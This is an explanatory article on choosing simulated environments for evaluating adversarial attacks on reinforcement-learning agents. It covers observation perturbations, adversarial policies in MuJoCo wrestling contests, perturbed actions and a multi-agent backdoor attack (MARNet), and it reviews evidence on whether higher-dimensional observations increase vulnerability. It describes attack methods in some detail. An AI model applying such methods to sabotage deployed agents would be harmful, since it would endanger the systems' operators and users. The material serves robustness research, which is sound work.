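# Choosing simulated environments for evaluating adversarial attacks on agents

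## What is tested when an agent is attacked in simulation?

An adversarial attack on a learned agent is a deliberate attempt to make it fail at its task. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, balances a robot or drives a car. The attacker may alter the agent's camera image, interfere with its movements or get in its way. Researchers test nearly all of these attacks in simulators, where a robot can fall over thousands of times without damaging anything. The outcome therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated world they choose.

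### How an agent acts in a simulator

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. The simulated world is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps the observation to an action. The environment then moves to its next state and returns a new observation and a reward, which is high when things go well.

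*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the software library that many researchers use for this loop. Its two main commands are "reset", which puts the environment in a starting state, and "step", which carries out one action. An episode starts with a reset and ends either when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as lying on the ground (termination), or when the simulator stops it because time has run out (truncation).

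The usual notation for all this is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $R$ the reward function, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return:

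$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

If the agent sees only part of the state, the model also needs a set of observations and a rule for how states produce them, and it is called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. When researchers test a trained agent, they commonly sum its rewards over an episode without discounting.

Hopper, a standard test task, illustrates these symbols. The *Hopper* page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, describes a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. The observation has 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The action is three torques, one for each joint. At every step the agent earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends early if the torso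 sinks to a height of 0.7 or leans by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

### What the attacker must be able to do

The agent under attack, called the victim, normally has a fixed policy and does not learn during the attack. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) defends this assumption on the grounds that engineers who build safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

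An attacker needs write access to the victim's input to carry out an *observation perturbation*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal account. A function $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, and the victim draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment still transitions from the true $s$. The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the victim anything, so $\nu(s)$ must lie in a set $B(s)$ of permitted readings, typically those in which no number differs from its true value by more than a small $\epsilon$.

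How the attacker finds a damaging perturbation depends on what it knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and can calculate which way to push each input. The simplest recipe, which Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied to game-playing agents, adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

to the input $x$, where $J$ grows as the policy moves away from the action it would otherwise favour. A black-box attacker lacks the network. It can train a policy of its own on the same task, compute the perturbation for that one, and hope that it carries over.

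An *adversarial policy* needs no access to the victim's input. The attacker must be able to control another agent in the same environment, and it affects what the victim observes only by moving. In the formal model of Gleave and colleagues, the next state depends on both agents' actions, $T(s, a_\alpha, a_v)$, with $\alpha$ for the adversary and $v$ for the victim. Since the victim's policy never changes, its behaviour can go into the dynamics along with gravity and friction:

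$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker is left with a one-player problem, which it can solve with ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs to play against the victim many times but does not need the victim's weights.

*Perturbed actions* require an attacker who can change a command after the policy issues it and before the environment carries it out. The victim observes the world correctly and chooses well, but the environment executes a different command.

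An attacker needs access to the victim's training to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until the agent observes a chosen trigger. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MARNet, a backdoor attack on teams of cooperating agents. MARNet combines a trigger in the environment with altered actions and rewards. The team performs normally in a clean environment but much worse under the attack, even if only a few members can see the trigger.

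These attacks support different conclusions, though they are easy to confuse because they all end with the victim choosing bad actions. A victim that fails when an attacker rewrites its sensor readings may be safe from anyone who lacks access to its sensors.

### Three kinds of environment

The smallest environments are toy worlds in which the agent pushes a point along a line or across a plane. In the point-mass task from *dm_control* (2020), DeepMind's collection of control tasks, the agent observes four numbers, two for the point's position and two for its velocity. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the point is inside a target at the centre.

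Many simulated robot tasks run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The robot usually receives proprioceptive observations, which are numbers for its joint positions, velocities and sometimes contact forces, with no camera images. Examples include Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, whose observation has 17 numbers according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. The observation for Humanoid, a three-dimensional figure with arms and legs, has 348.

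In the remaining kind of environment, the agent sees images. The classic example is a set of Atari 2600 games. Huang and colleagues gave their agents the last four screens, each converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so each input had 28,224 numbers.

| Environment | Numbers in one observation | What the agent chooses at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 4 | 2 pushes |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques |
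| Walker2d | 17 | 6 torques |
| Humanoid | 348 | 17 torques |
| Atari, four frames | 28,224 | 1 of up to 18 joystick moves |

The boundaries are not strict. A short piece of code in *dm_control* replaces a task's numerical observations with images of the same scene, so an agent can observe the same cart and pole as five numbers or as thousands of pixels. Environments with the same name can also differ between libraries. Hopper has 15 observed numbers in *dm_control* and 11 in Gymnasium, while Humanoid has 67 and 348, so a result on Humanoid means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

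### Realism

People who call an environment realistic may be referring to its physics. MuJoCo robots are more realistic in this sense than a point mass, since they have limbs, weight and contact with the ground, but they are poor models of real robots. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* states that the models date from around 2012 and "are not realistic relative to actual robot systems". Version 5 lets researchers load models of commercial robots instead, but the old models remain the default.

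Gymnasium's Hopper receives its own height and joint angles exactly and without delay, which no physical machine does. The software behind *dm_control* lets a task designer add noise to a simulated sensor, delay its readings, or make it update less often. These options matter for observation perturbations because a victim trained only on perfect readings has had no chance to learn to cope with slightly wrong ones.

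The test also depends on what the experimenter allows the attacker to do. Gleave and colleagues note that a pedestrian or another driver can change what a self-driving car's camera sees only by moving. They cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A contest between two crude simulated robots can therefore be more realistic in this respect than a photographic driving simulator in which the attacker edits the image. Which kind of realism matters depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about who could carry out an attack, realistic limits on the attacker matter far more than realistic physics.

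### Dimensionality

"High-dimensional" is just as ambiguous. The obvious measure is observation dimensionality, which counts every value the agent receives, though many can be redundant. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 348 values, of which 45 are positions and velocities. The other 303 are masses and inertias, velocities of body parts, and forces, much of which follows from the 45. An older edition of the page lists 376 values. In version 5, the maintainers removed 28 that were always zero, which shrank the observation by 7 percent without losing any information.

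An attacker who perturbs observations usually controls every number in the victim's observation and can set them to combinations that no real body could produce, whereas an adversarial policy controls only the part that describes the adversary. In the contests that Gleave and colleagues studied, this part was the position of the adversary's joints, which took 15 numbers for a four-legged robot and 24 for a humanoid.

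An Atari game's scene varies in far fewer ways than its pixel count suggests. A full-size screen has 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 colour values, but the console's entire working memory, which the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page for these games offers as an alternative observation, is 128 bytes. Nearly all of the possible images never occur in play, but an attacker who can edit pixels can still produce them.

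An environment can also have a large observation without being realistic. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a point-mass environment in which the experimenter chooses the number of axes and the agent observes two numbers for each. With ten axes the agent observes 20 numbers, more than in Walker2d, but the environment is still a row of points sliding back and forth. Such environments are useful because a researcher can change the size of the observation without changing the physics, whereas moving from Hopper to Humanoid changes the body, the task and the observation together.

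### Rerun and replication

Reproducing a result can mean a rerun, which uses the original code, victim and environment to check that the reported numbers come out again. It can also mean a replication, which uses a new implementation or newly trained victims to check that the weakness was not peculiar to one network. Replication is the harder test. Huang and colleagues note that even a network's random starting weights affect which situations it encounters in training, so two policies trained for the same task could differ considerably.

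A rerun also needs the same version of the same environment. By convention, Gymnasium's developers raise an environment's version number whenever they change its behaviour. For example, version 4 of the Atari games always carries out the agent's chosen action, while version 5 repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 percent. If a paper reports an attack result without the version, readers can't tell which behaviour the victim faced.

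### What a demonstration needs

The victim has to be good at its task before the attack, because a bad victim can look robust. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state world in which the best ordinary policy earns no reward once an attacker falsifies its observations. A policy that acts at random still earns reward, because its actions don't depend on its observations. Huang and colleagues avoided weak victims by attacking only policies that scored within 80 percent of the maximum.

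A high score may not show that an agent relies on what it sees. Atari games are deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness, so an agent can reach a top score by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Perturbing its observations would then have no effect. Version 5 of the Atari environments occasionally repeats an action to prevent this.

The experiment also needs a baseline that disturbs the victim without targeting its weaknesses. For observation perturbations, the natural choice is random noise of the same maximum size. For adversarial policies, it is an opponent that moves randomly or stays still; Gleave and colleagues used both. Without a baseline, one cannot tell whether the attack exploits the victim or the victim fails whenever anything is unfamiliar.

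What counts as evidence is then the loss beyond the baseline. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, report the figures needed to work it out. They trained 17 agents per method, took the median performer and averaged its return over 50 episodes. The results for agents with standard training, with the same limit $\epsilon$ for the noise and the attacks within each task, were:

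| Task | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3081 | 2923 | 79 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5048 | 4463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5381 | 5329 | −3107 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, noise lowers the victim's score by 52 points, while a perturbation of the same size lowers it by 8,488 when an attacker chooses the direction. This gap is clear evidence that the attacker's choice matters. On HalfCheetah, a running two-legged figure, noise alone lowers the score by 585 points, so a weak attack that lowered it by 600 would have shown almost nothing about the effect of choosing the direction.

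Studies of adversarial policies usually count games won instead of points lost. Other studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials or time steps in which the attack has its intended effect. The same subtraction applies to all of these measures, but the results are not comparable across measures.

The choice of attack matters as much as the baseline. Li and colleagues also attacked the same Ant victim with a weaker method that chooses perturbations using an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. The return fell only to 4,696. If they had tried only this method, the agent would have looked fairly robust. A small drop in return under one attack does not establish an upper limit on the drop a better attack could cause.

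## Are agents that observe more easier to attack?

The main evidence that agents that observe more are easier to attack comes from simulated wrestling. Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies to fight two kinds of robot, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". The adversaries won far more often against humanoids, which observe more numbers about their opponent than ants do. They concluded that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls a larger part of its observation. If that is right, researchers who test an attack in an environment where agents observe little may miss a weakness that would appear where agents observe more. But observation size is one of several possible causes of the gap, and experiments on image classifiers give mixed support for this explanation.

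### The contests and the attack

Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI built the contests in MuJoCo and released the players they had trained. Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four contests:

- **You Shall Not Pass:** a humanoid runner wins by reaching a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins by stopping it.
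- **Kick and Defend:** two humanoids play a penalty shootout.
- **Sumo Humans:** two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen.
- **Sumo Ants:** two ants play by the same rules.

Gleave and colleagues changed one rule of the original sumo contests. A game had been a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it, but they counted such a fall as a loss so that an adversary could win without contact.

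The released players learned by self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. There was one victim for You Shall Not Pass, three each for Kick and Defend and for Sumo Humans, and four for Sumo Ants. Another team had trained them to be good at these games, so the attackers could not have made them weak, even by accident.

Freezing the victim leaves the attacker with a one-player problem, because the victim then reacts to a given situation with the same probabilities every time. When two players learn at once, each one's best move depends on what the other is learning. The attacker can't see inside the frozen victim, so it still has to learn the victim's reactions by playing, even if it knows the simulator's physics.

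An attacker's strategy may become useless when the victim changes its own. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An attacker that trains against a victim who always plays rock soon learns to always play paper. It wins every game until the victim switches to scissors, and then it loses every game.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of its victim's training. Each run took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim, kept the best one and counted its wins over 1,000 games.

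### Blinding the victim

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary opponent stops the runner in 47 percent of games, while the adversary stops it in 86 percent. The adversary drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

An opponent's strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain this effect, since the random and motionless baseline opponents both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 percent, presumably because a kicker can miss on its own, so wins in that contest are weaker evidence of an attack.

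Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. The random opponent pushed this activity almost as far from its normal pattern as the adversary did but rarely won, so unfamiliar observations are evidently not enough to beat these victims.

In the most informative test, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. They left the runner's policy and the adversary unchanged.

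| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking makes the runner worse against an ordinary opponent, but the adversary then almost never beats it. The bodies, physics and rules are the same in both columns, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner observes.

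This result is strange because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a fact that doesn't help, so an extra fact never makes it worse off on average. But the runner has learned to use its opponent's position in a way that works against familiar opponents and fails badly against this one. Gleave and colleagues describe a trade-off in which observing more improves performance in ordinary play but gives an attacker more to exploit.

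The masking test supports only part of that claim. It compares a runner that observes all of its opponent's joint positions with one that observes none of them. It shows that the adversary needs the runner to observe these positions, but not that the adversary would do better if the runner observed more.

Not every adversarial policy works this way. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut that adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, but it did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. A runner can trip over an obstacle no matter how few numbers it observes, so a win rate alone isn't enough to tell how much of an attack depends on observation.

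### Ants and humanoids

Gleave and colleagues compared the two sumo contests to test whether victims are easier to attack when adversaries control more of the numbers the victims observe. The adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants, where they control 15 of these numbers, than in Sumo Humans, where they control 24.

Two contests can't isolate the effect of dimensionality, because the bodies differ in other ways. A bad action that topples a two-legged humanoid may only make a four-legged ant stumble. The attack also had an advantage against humanoids, because Gleave and colleagues tuned its main training settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, then used the same settings for Sumo Ants.

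The figure of 24 also overstates the adversary's freedom in Sumo Humans. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary can lie down and twist its joints however it likes. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) explains that this is impossible in Sumo Humans because an adversary that falls over loses immediately. It learns to kneel in the centre of the arena instead. It still controls 24 numbers, but it can't safely use many combinations of them.

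Results also vary widely between victims that observe the same amount. One of the three humanoid wrestlers fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against the other two, adversaries won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. All three victims have the same body, follow the same rules and observe the same 24 numbers, but they were trained with different random seeds. If chance in training can change the result by some 40 points, it is hard to attribute a difference between two contests to nine extra numbers.

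How one counts draws also matters. Bui and colleagues compared the original attack with two newer ones in the same contests. Guo and colleagues' attack also rewards the adversary when the victim does badly. Bui and colleagues' own attack does this too and adds an imitator, a network that learns to copy the victim from its past games. The imitator predicts the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. The table shows results from 1,000 games per pairing, with the remaining games drawn.

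| Opponent | Sumo Humans: opponent wins | Sumo Humans: victim wins | Sumo Ants: opponent wins | Sumo Ants: victim wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 7% | 93% | 39% | 44% |
| Original attack | 22% | 39% | 10% | 59% |
| Attack with changed reward | 36% | 23% | 2% | 19% |
| Attack with imitator | 73% | 12% | 2% | 19% |

The newer attacks cut the ant victim's wins from 44 to 19 percent, which is a serious failure for an agent whose job is to win. Counting only the attacker's wins makes the ants look nearly immune, because all three attacks beat them less often than an ordinary opponent does. Bui and colleagues explain that an ant can easily get a draw by dropping to the ground before anyone touches it. Wins are therefore rare, and the newer adversaries learn to play for draws. The original adversary had no reason to do this, since its reward treated a draw as a loss.

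This explanation makes sense only under the original rule, since an ant that fell untouched would lose under the rule that Gleave and colleagues describe. The two papers' sumo results may therefore not be directly comparable. The best attacks cut the humanoid victim's win rate from 93 percent to 12 percent. The ant victim's win rate falls much less, but still ends at only 19 percent.

### The linear argument

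The idea that dimensionality matters came from research on image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy put forward the standard argument in 2014. It begins with the simplest part of a neural network, a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose the victim takes one action when this sum is above some threshold and another when it is below. An attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the sum as much as possible, it increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. The sum then rises by

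$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

None of these changes cancel out, so many tiny ones can add up to a large one. How fast the total grows with $n$ depends on the weights. If their average size stays the same as inputs are added, the total grows in proportion to $n$. But the weights as a whole then get larger too, which makes the comparison unfair. A fairer one fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. If all the weights are equal in size, each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker can shift the sum by

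$$\epsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

No other weight vector of length 1 lets the attacker shift the sum further. If all the weight is on a single input, the attacker can shift the sum by only $\epsilon$, however many other inputs there are. With random noise, where a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon$ for any $n$. So an attacker can shift the sum by at most $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as random noise of the same size typically does.

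| Inputs the attacker controls | $n$ | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's joints in Sumo Ants | 15 | $3.9\,\epsilon$ |
| Opponent's joints in Sumo Humans | 24 | $4.9\,\epsilon$ |
| Four Atari frames | 28,224 | $168\,\epsilon$ |

The shift for the humanoids is only 26 percent larger than for the ants. This could matter for a victim that was already close to its threshold, but it poorly explains such a large gap in wins. If the argument is right, dimensionality should have a clear effect when we compare robots with image-based agents, for which the shift is more than thirty times as large.

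The argument also fits adversarial policies poorly, because it assumes the attacker can change every input separately by a small amount. An adversary in a wrestling match can move its joints a long way, but only into positions that its body and the rules allow.

### Does the victim gain from extra inputs too?

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains why the vulnerability of real networks might grow as $\sqrt{n}$. Engineers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. The sum of the weights' sizes then grows as $\sqrt{n}$. The paper proves that vulnerability grows at the same rate in most standard networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

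Training could undo this, so they tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The networks were equally accurate on ordinary images at every size, but those trained on larger images were easier to attack. Their total sensitivity to small changes in the input still grew as $\sqrt{n}$. The largest images had 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, which corresponds to an eightfold increase in sensitivity.

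They also trained networks on images that an attacker had already perturbed, a defence called adversarial training. As they made this training stronger, the effect of image size weakened and eventually disappeared, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce growth with $\sqrt{n}$, but a different training method can prevent it.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the linear argument itself. They point out that as inputs are added, the attacker's shift grows, but so does the sum that it is trying to change. Suppose that two classes of image differ by $\delta$ in every input, in the direction that the weights favour. With equal weights of total length 1, the classes are $\delta\sqrt{n}$ apart, and the attacker can move an image by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. To reach the midpoint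 between the classes, it needs

$$\epsilon\sqrt{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta$$

The number of inputs cancels out, so it does not by itself affect how much each input must change to fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin checked this with a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, using images of 28 by 28 pixels and versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many inputs. The classifier made errors on 2.7 percent of ordinary images at both sizes. To fool it on 99 percent of the images, they needed a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each length by the number of pixels per side gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

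These two results are compatible. Random weights are unrelated to the differences between classes, so adding inputs helps the attacker without making the classes easier to tell apart. The weights of Tanay and Griffin's trained classifier resembled an average 3 minus an average 7, so each new input helped the classifier about as much as the attacker. So an agent that observes more is easier to attack if it has become sensitive to things that don't help with its task.

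Tanay and Griffin also built an example in which having many inputs does not make a classifier easier to attack. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs learned to ignore the left half. An attacker could change its answer only by recoloring the right half, which a person would notice.

Their own explanation is that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between two classes tilts. Training examples usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction with little variation barely affects how the classifier labels those examples, so ordinary training may not correct the tilt. But the boundary now passes close to the examples, and an attacker can cross it with a small step in that direction. In one calculation, where the variation in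 this direction was a millionth of that in the main one, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed the classification of only 0.2 percent of the data.

For a robot, this suggests that redundancy among observations may matter more than their number. Much of Gymnasium's Humanoid observation follows from 45 positions and velocities. Readings that always change together leave many directions in which the training data hardly vary. An attacker who edits sensor readings can make them contradict each other, which moves the victim's observation in those directions. An adversarial policy can't do this, because its body can only take physically possible positions. Redundant observations should therefore make a robot more vulnerable to observation perturbations than to adversarial policies, though the sumo contests don't test this.

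### The limits of any classifier

The experiments above concern particular classifiers. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked what holds for every possible classifier. They treat an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. If a classifier assigns some class to less than half of the cube, the other classes fill more than half. When $n is large, almost every point in the cube is close to any set that fills at least half of it, so most points in the first class's region are close to a point that the classifier labels differently.

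This leads to a lower limit on the probability that the classifier gets a random image of the class wrong or that an attacker can make it do so with a change of length $\epsilon$:

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the highest probability density of the class, which measures how tightly its images cluster. If the attacker may change each value by a fixed amount on average, $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the exponential term shrinks very quickly. $U$ can grow as quickly as that term shrinks, because neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar and so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube. If $U$ is large enough, the limit falls below zero and gives no information, so the formula does not show that attacks on large images are unavoidable.

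Shafahi and colleagues show this exactly for enlarged versions of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They replace each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. They then prove that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length $\epsilon$ with at least a given probability if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length $b\epsilon$ with at least that probability. Enlarging an image also multiplies its own length by $b$, so the attacker needs the same change per pixel.

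We can turn a classifier for the original digits into one for the enlarged digits by first averaging each block back into a single pixel. Averaging shrinks any perturbation by at least a factor of $b$, so the enlarged digits are no harder to protect than the originals. They are no easier either, because we can use a robust classifier for enlarged digits on the originals by enlarging them first.

In the experiments, ordinary training still produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on larger digits. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a classifier doubled in length when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled again at 112, as the theorem implies for the best possible classifiers. The larger images contained nothing new, so the extra vulnerability after ordinary training came from how the classifiers had learned.

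Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class datasets with nearly the same number of inputs per image: digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 inputs) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072). The photograph classifier was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs and conclude that the data matter more than the number of dimensions. Gleave and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that high-dimensional inputs make classifiers more vulnerable, but that is at best part of its findings.

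### Images with real detail

Copying pixels adds inputs but no information, whereas a better camera adds both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also experimented with about 80,000 photographs at 256 pixels per side and with shrunken copies of them. Vulnerability again rose with image size. But after adversarial training, networks given the full-size photographs balanced accuracy and robustness better than networks given the shrunken ones. A victim can therefore use real detail to defend itself if it is trained to do so.

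Larger images aren't always easier to attack, even after ordinary training. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized the images in three standard datasets and tried several attacks. As the images grew, the classifiers first became more robust and then less so, except under one strong attack, where there was no initial improvement. They suspect that networks with very small inputs overfit, since these networks were also less accurate on unperturbed images.

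The most thorough experiment comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Each picture had the same subject at every size, and the larger versions contained real detail. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, using four network designs and four approaches to defence, including no defence.

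For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change per value that fooled it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest image sizes. The last column is the change per value multiplied by the number of values in the image, which rises from 12,288 to 480,000.

| Dataset | Change needed at 64 × 64 | Change needed at 400 × 400 | Change per value | Total squared change |
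|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | falls 15-fold | rises 2.5-fold |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | falls 6-fold | rises 7-fold |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | falls 23-fold | rises 1.7-fold |

Larger images were thus easier to attack in that each value needed a smaller change, which is a sensible measure if the attacker wants to avoid notice. But they needed a larger total change, so whether higher dimensionality helps attackers depends on how we measure the size of an attack.

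The table also roughly tests the two linear arguments. When the number of inputs rises 39-fold, the squared change needed per value should fall 39-fold if extra inputs help only the attacker, and not at all if they help the victim equally. All three datasets lie between these predictions. Dimensionality seems to matter for realistic images, but less than the first argument implies, and by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

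One of the network designs uses CLIP, an existing image network, and resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the network always receives the same number of inputs. For the undefended version on the seed photographs, the change needed per value still fell tenfold between the smallest and largest pictures, which the size of the network's own input can't explain.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated how much of the cube each class of image occupies. That volume shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. This makes $U$ so large that the limit from Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero and can't account for the attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the way neural networks learn.

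### Weak victims and weak searches

A failed attack can mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker searched badly. In the classifier experiments, the attacker usually has the network's weights, so it can compute its changes directly whether there are 24 inputs or 28,224. It can still miss the worst perturbation, and Shafahi and colleagues note that one may exist but be too hard to compute. But search is much less of an obstacle for this attacker than for one that has to learn by playing.

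An adversarial policy's win rate therefore gives only a lower limit on how vulnerable the victim is, and the true level can be much higher. Bui and colleagues found that the original attack won 22 percent of games against a humanoid wrestler, while the attack with an imitator won 73 percent against the same wrestler.

The better attack did not do the same in Sumo Ants, where the adversary still won 2 percent of the time. This suggests that an ant really is hard to beat under those rules. But the newer adversaries were playing for draws, so their few wins don't show how often an adversary could win if it tried only to win.

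More dimensions can also make the search for an attack harder. Each extra joint gives the adversary more ways to confuse its victim, but the adversary also has to learn to control that joint. The harder search becomes a serious problem for an attacker that must search through images without access to the victim's network. Adversarial policies can still work in low-dimensional environments, as one did in the toy world Blockland.

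A better test would keep the contest and both bodies the same and change only how many of its opponent's joints the victim observes. The masked runner provides the two extremes, but it learned to play while observing all of its opponent's joint positions and lost them only afterward. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to train new victims for each number of visible joints and tune the attack equally well for all of them. They would also need many victims at each setting, because the three humanoid wrestlers differed so much.

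## What can point-mass and other toy environments show?

Toy environments are most useful for checking attack methods, because a researcher can sometimes calculate the worst possible attack and see how close a method comes to it. They can also show that an attack doesn't need a complicated body or a long list of observations. They provide weaker evidence that an agent is robust, since a simple world may give an attacker little to exploit. But they run fast, so researchers can train many victims, which is hard with simulated wrestlers.

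### Calculating the worst attack

Imagine a point on a line that tries to stay at zero. At each step it reads its position $x$ from a sensor and moves back by $k$ times the reading. An attacker can add an error $d$ to the reading, of size at most $e$. The next position is

$$x' = x - k(x + d) = (1-k)x - kd$$

With no attacker, each step multiplies the point's distance from zero by $|1-k|$, so the point settles at zero for any $k$ between 0 and 2. An attacker can add up to $ke$ to the distance at each step. The largest displacement it can sustain, $X$, is the one at which this addition exactly replaces what the controller removes:

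$$X = |1-k|X + ke, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = \frac{ke}{1-|1-k|}$$

Suppose that $e$ is 0.1, and compare a controller with $k = 0.5$ to one with $k = 1.5$. The first moves halfway back to zero at each step. The other overshoots and lands half as far away on the opposite side. Without an attacker they perform equally well, since both halve the distance at every step. Under attack they differ:

| Attacker's choice of error | Displacement, $k = 0.5$ | Displacement, $k = 1.5$ |
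|---|---|---|
| Always +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 with a random sign at each step (typical displacement) | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Best possible | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Against the overshooting controller, the best attacker flips the sign of the error at every step. If the point starts at zero, the attacker can drive it to 0.15, then −0.225, then 0.2625, with the swings approaching 0.3 in each direction.

An attack algorithm that tried only constant errors would rate the two controllers as equally robust. If the victim were a walking robot, a researcher might never learn that the algorithm had missed two thirds of the possible displacement, but here the formula gives the maximum to compare against. The formula also holds for any number of axes if each has its own sensor error, so a researcher can add axes to see when an algorithm starts to fall short of the optimum.

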